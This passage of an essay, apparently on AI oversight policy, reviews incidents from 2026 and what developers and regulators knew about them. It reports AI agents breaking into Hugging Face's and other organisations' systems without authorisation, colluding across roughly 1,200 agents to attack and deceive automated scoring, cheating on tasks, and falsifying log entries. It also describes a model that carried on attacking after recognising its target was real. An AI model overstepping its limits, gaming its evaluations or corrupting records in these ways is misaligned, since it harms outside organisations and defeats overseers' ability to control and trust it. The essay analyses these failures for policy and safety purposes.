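| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

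Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, although it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

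OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to trace it to its own agents, then told the public one day later, which was commendably quick. But its agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI traced the breach to them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, partly because the right people didn't have the information. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise how significant those messages were. Nuclear utilities had a similar problem before Three Mile Island. The claim that "the developer knows best" assumes that knowledge is shared across the company, but the employee who has seen a problem may never speak to the one who decides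 whether a test continues.

OpenAI's records already contained more evidence. After the breach, the company reviewed the written reasoning that models had produced in millions of training and test runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the main model involved, and that agents had begun to share more serious information without permission. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating, because an agent that found a forbidden shortcut still got credit for the right answer. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has installed since would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings benefit from hindsight, as OpenAI acknowledges about its searches, because a pattern in millions of records is much easier to find after an accident has shown what to look for.

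### What outsiders added

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they also gave helping the group as a reason to take part.

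METR's explanation of the attack differs from OpenAI's. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same account. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out that their tasks were impossible. They also expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI had not installed such a check.

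The difference matters for choosing a safeguard. If agents attack a website to steal answers, making the answers harder to find might solve the problem. That would do little to stop agents that want to deceive the scoring system. Against those agents, the developer would do better to remove impossible tasks and watch for attempts to interfere with the scoring.

METR's account may not be final, because it did not cover the earlier training incidents and OpenAI had a wider set of records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither account was a reply to the other. They also differ on how reliable the records are. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, while OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors see.

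OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates, could remove confidential information, and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, which are the subjects a regulator would care about most. METR took no payment, but it admits that wanting to keep good relations with companies, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators, influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to those conclusions.

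METR also relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, because there were far too many for three people. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

Even so, the investigation is evidence against the claim that outsiders can't catch up in time. With access to the data and help from nine OpenAI researchers, three visitors produced a detailed account and a different explanation of the motive. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records it had selected. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first.

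### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. It told its testing partner and contacted the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

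Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Two of the models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise, and one of them published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. The oldest model, Opus 4.7, carried on even after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. An internal research model stopped once it reached that conclusion.

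Someone could have discovered that a model's test environment was online by checking the connection before the test began, without understanding the model's inner workings. Anthropic says that such checks and live monitoring would have helped, and an outside inspector with modest technical skills could have asked for both.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it admitted that it had no warning from its pre-release checks of "misalignment of this severity". It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult. This is closer to the ignorance Amodei described in 2025.

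Government testers can make mistakes too, so moving dangerous tests from companies to governments wouldn't by itself make them safe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of the institute's own tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. It may have spent some of the time between learning of the access and reporting it on establishing what had happened. But unless the government had noticed the access itself, it lost several weeks in which it could have checked its systems.

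| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Delay before discovery | Delay after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Public on 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest in April | 24 July | Organisations contacted on 27 July, public on 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 to 6 days |
| Medicare portal | June | August | Government told in September | About 2 months | About 1 month |

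Relying on developers to report what they know would not have prevented most of the delay in the first two cases, because the developers did not yet know about the incidents. The reporting period normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so a regulator would also need rules about how actively companies must look for them.

### What only the developers could find

These incidents also provide some of the best evidence that developers know their systems better than outsiders do. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the three breaches in six of them. An outside tester who repeated 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a breach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's records and its willingness to search them, the breaches might have remained unknown.

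Developers also acted on what they found. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic temporarily halted some training and security tests. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

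The Astra decision is probably the strongest point in the developers' favour. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own evidence, before the public had used the model. But by then it knew from the summer's incidents which behaviour to test for. It was also under close public scrutiny, so the decision is weaker evidence of how a developer would act without that scrutiny.

Anthropic's search has a similar limitation. It was quick and thorough, but the company started it only after OpenAI's disclosure, when some of the evidence was about three months old. A regulator that collected incident reports could warn every developer, much as aviation authorities do after a crash. METR has asked companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR had already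 documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### Ignorance, neglect or pressure

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents, and there is little sign that anyone had predicted its scale. The general danger was less of a surprise, because the European Code of Practice, finished a year earlier, already covered the possibility of models colluding. Identifying that danger didn't require access to OpenAI's models, although preventing it is much harder.

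When neither the developer nor the regulator can predict how a model will behave, a standard should require safeguards that work even if predictions are wrong, such as several independent barriers between a model under test and the internet. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, and now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Developers would have to help design the barriers, but a public body could require the barriers and hire people to try to get past them.

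OpenAI's poor use of what it knew explains more of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access in May, an alert in June and a serious compromise in early July. It has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An outsider could have written that rule without knowing how the model worked, though OpenAI's engineers are better placed to decide which alerts count as severe.

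A rule about pausing wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI paused its tests after the discovery on 5 July and resumed them two days later, once it had dealt with the weakness it had found, but the agents soon found another. The standard would also have to specify what a company must understand before it restarts, and perhaps require someone outside the team to agree.

Commercial pressure would be a stronger reason to take the decision away from developers, because understanding the risk doesn't stop a company from weakening its safeguards to save time. But there is little evidence that such pressure contributed to the breach. Closer monitoring and stricter isolation cost money and can slow research, and OpenAI introduced both on a large scale only after the breach. However, the model mainly responsible was never meant for sale, and neither OpenAI's report nor METR's shows that anyone kept the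 tests running to meet a deadline.

METR could not have settled the question because its terms excluded OpenAI's response. An investigation like the congressional one into the 737 MAX could explain why OpenAI's staff let the June test continue, or why the company resumed testing on 7 July, but nobody has published one.
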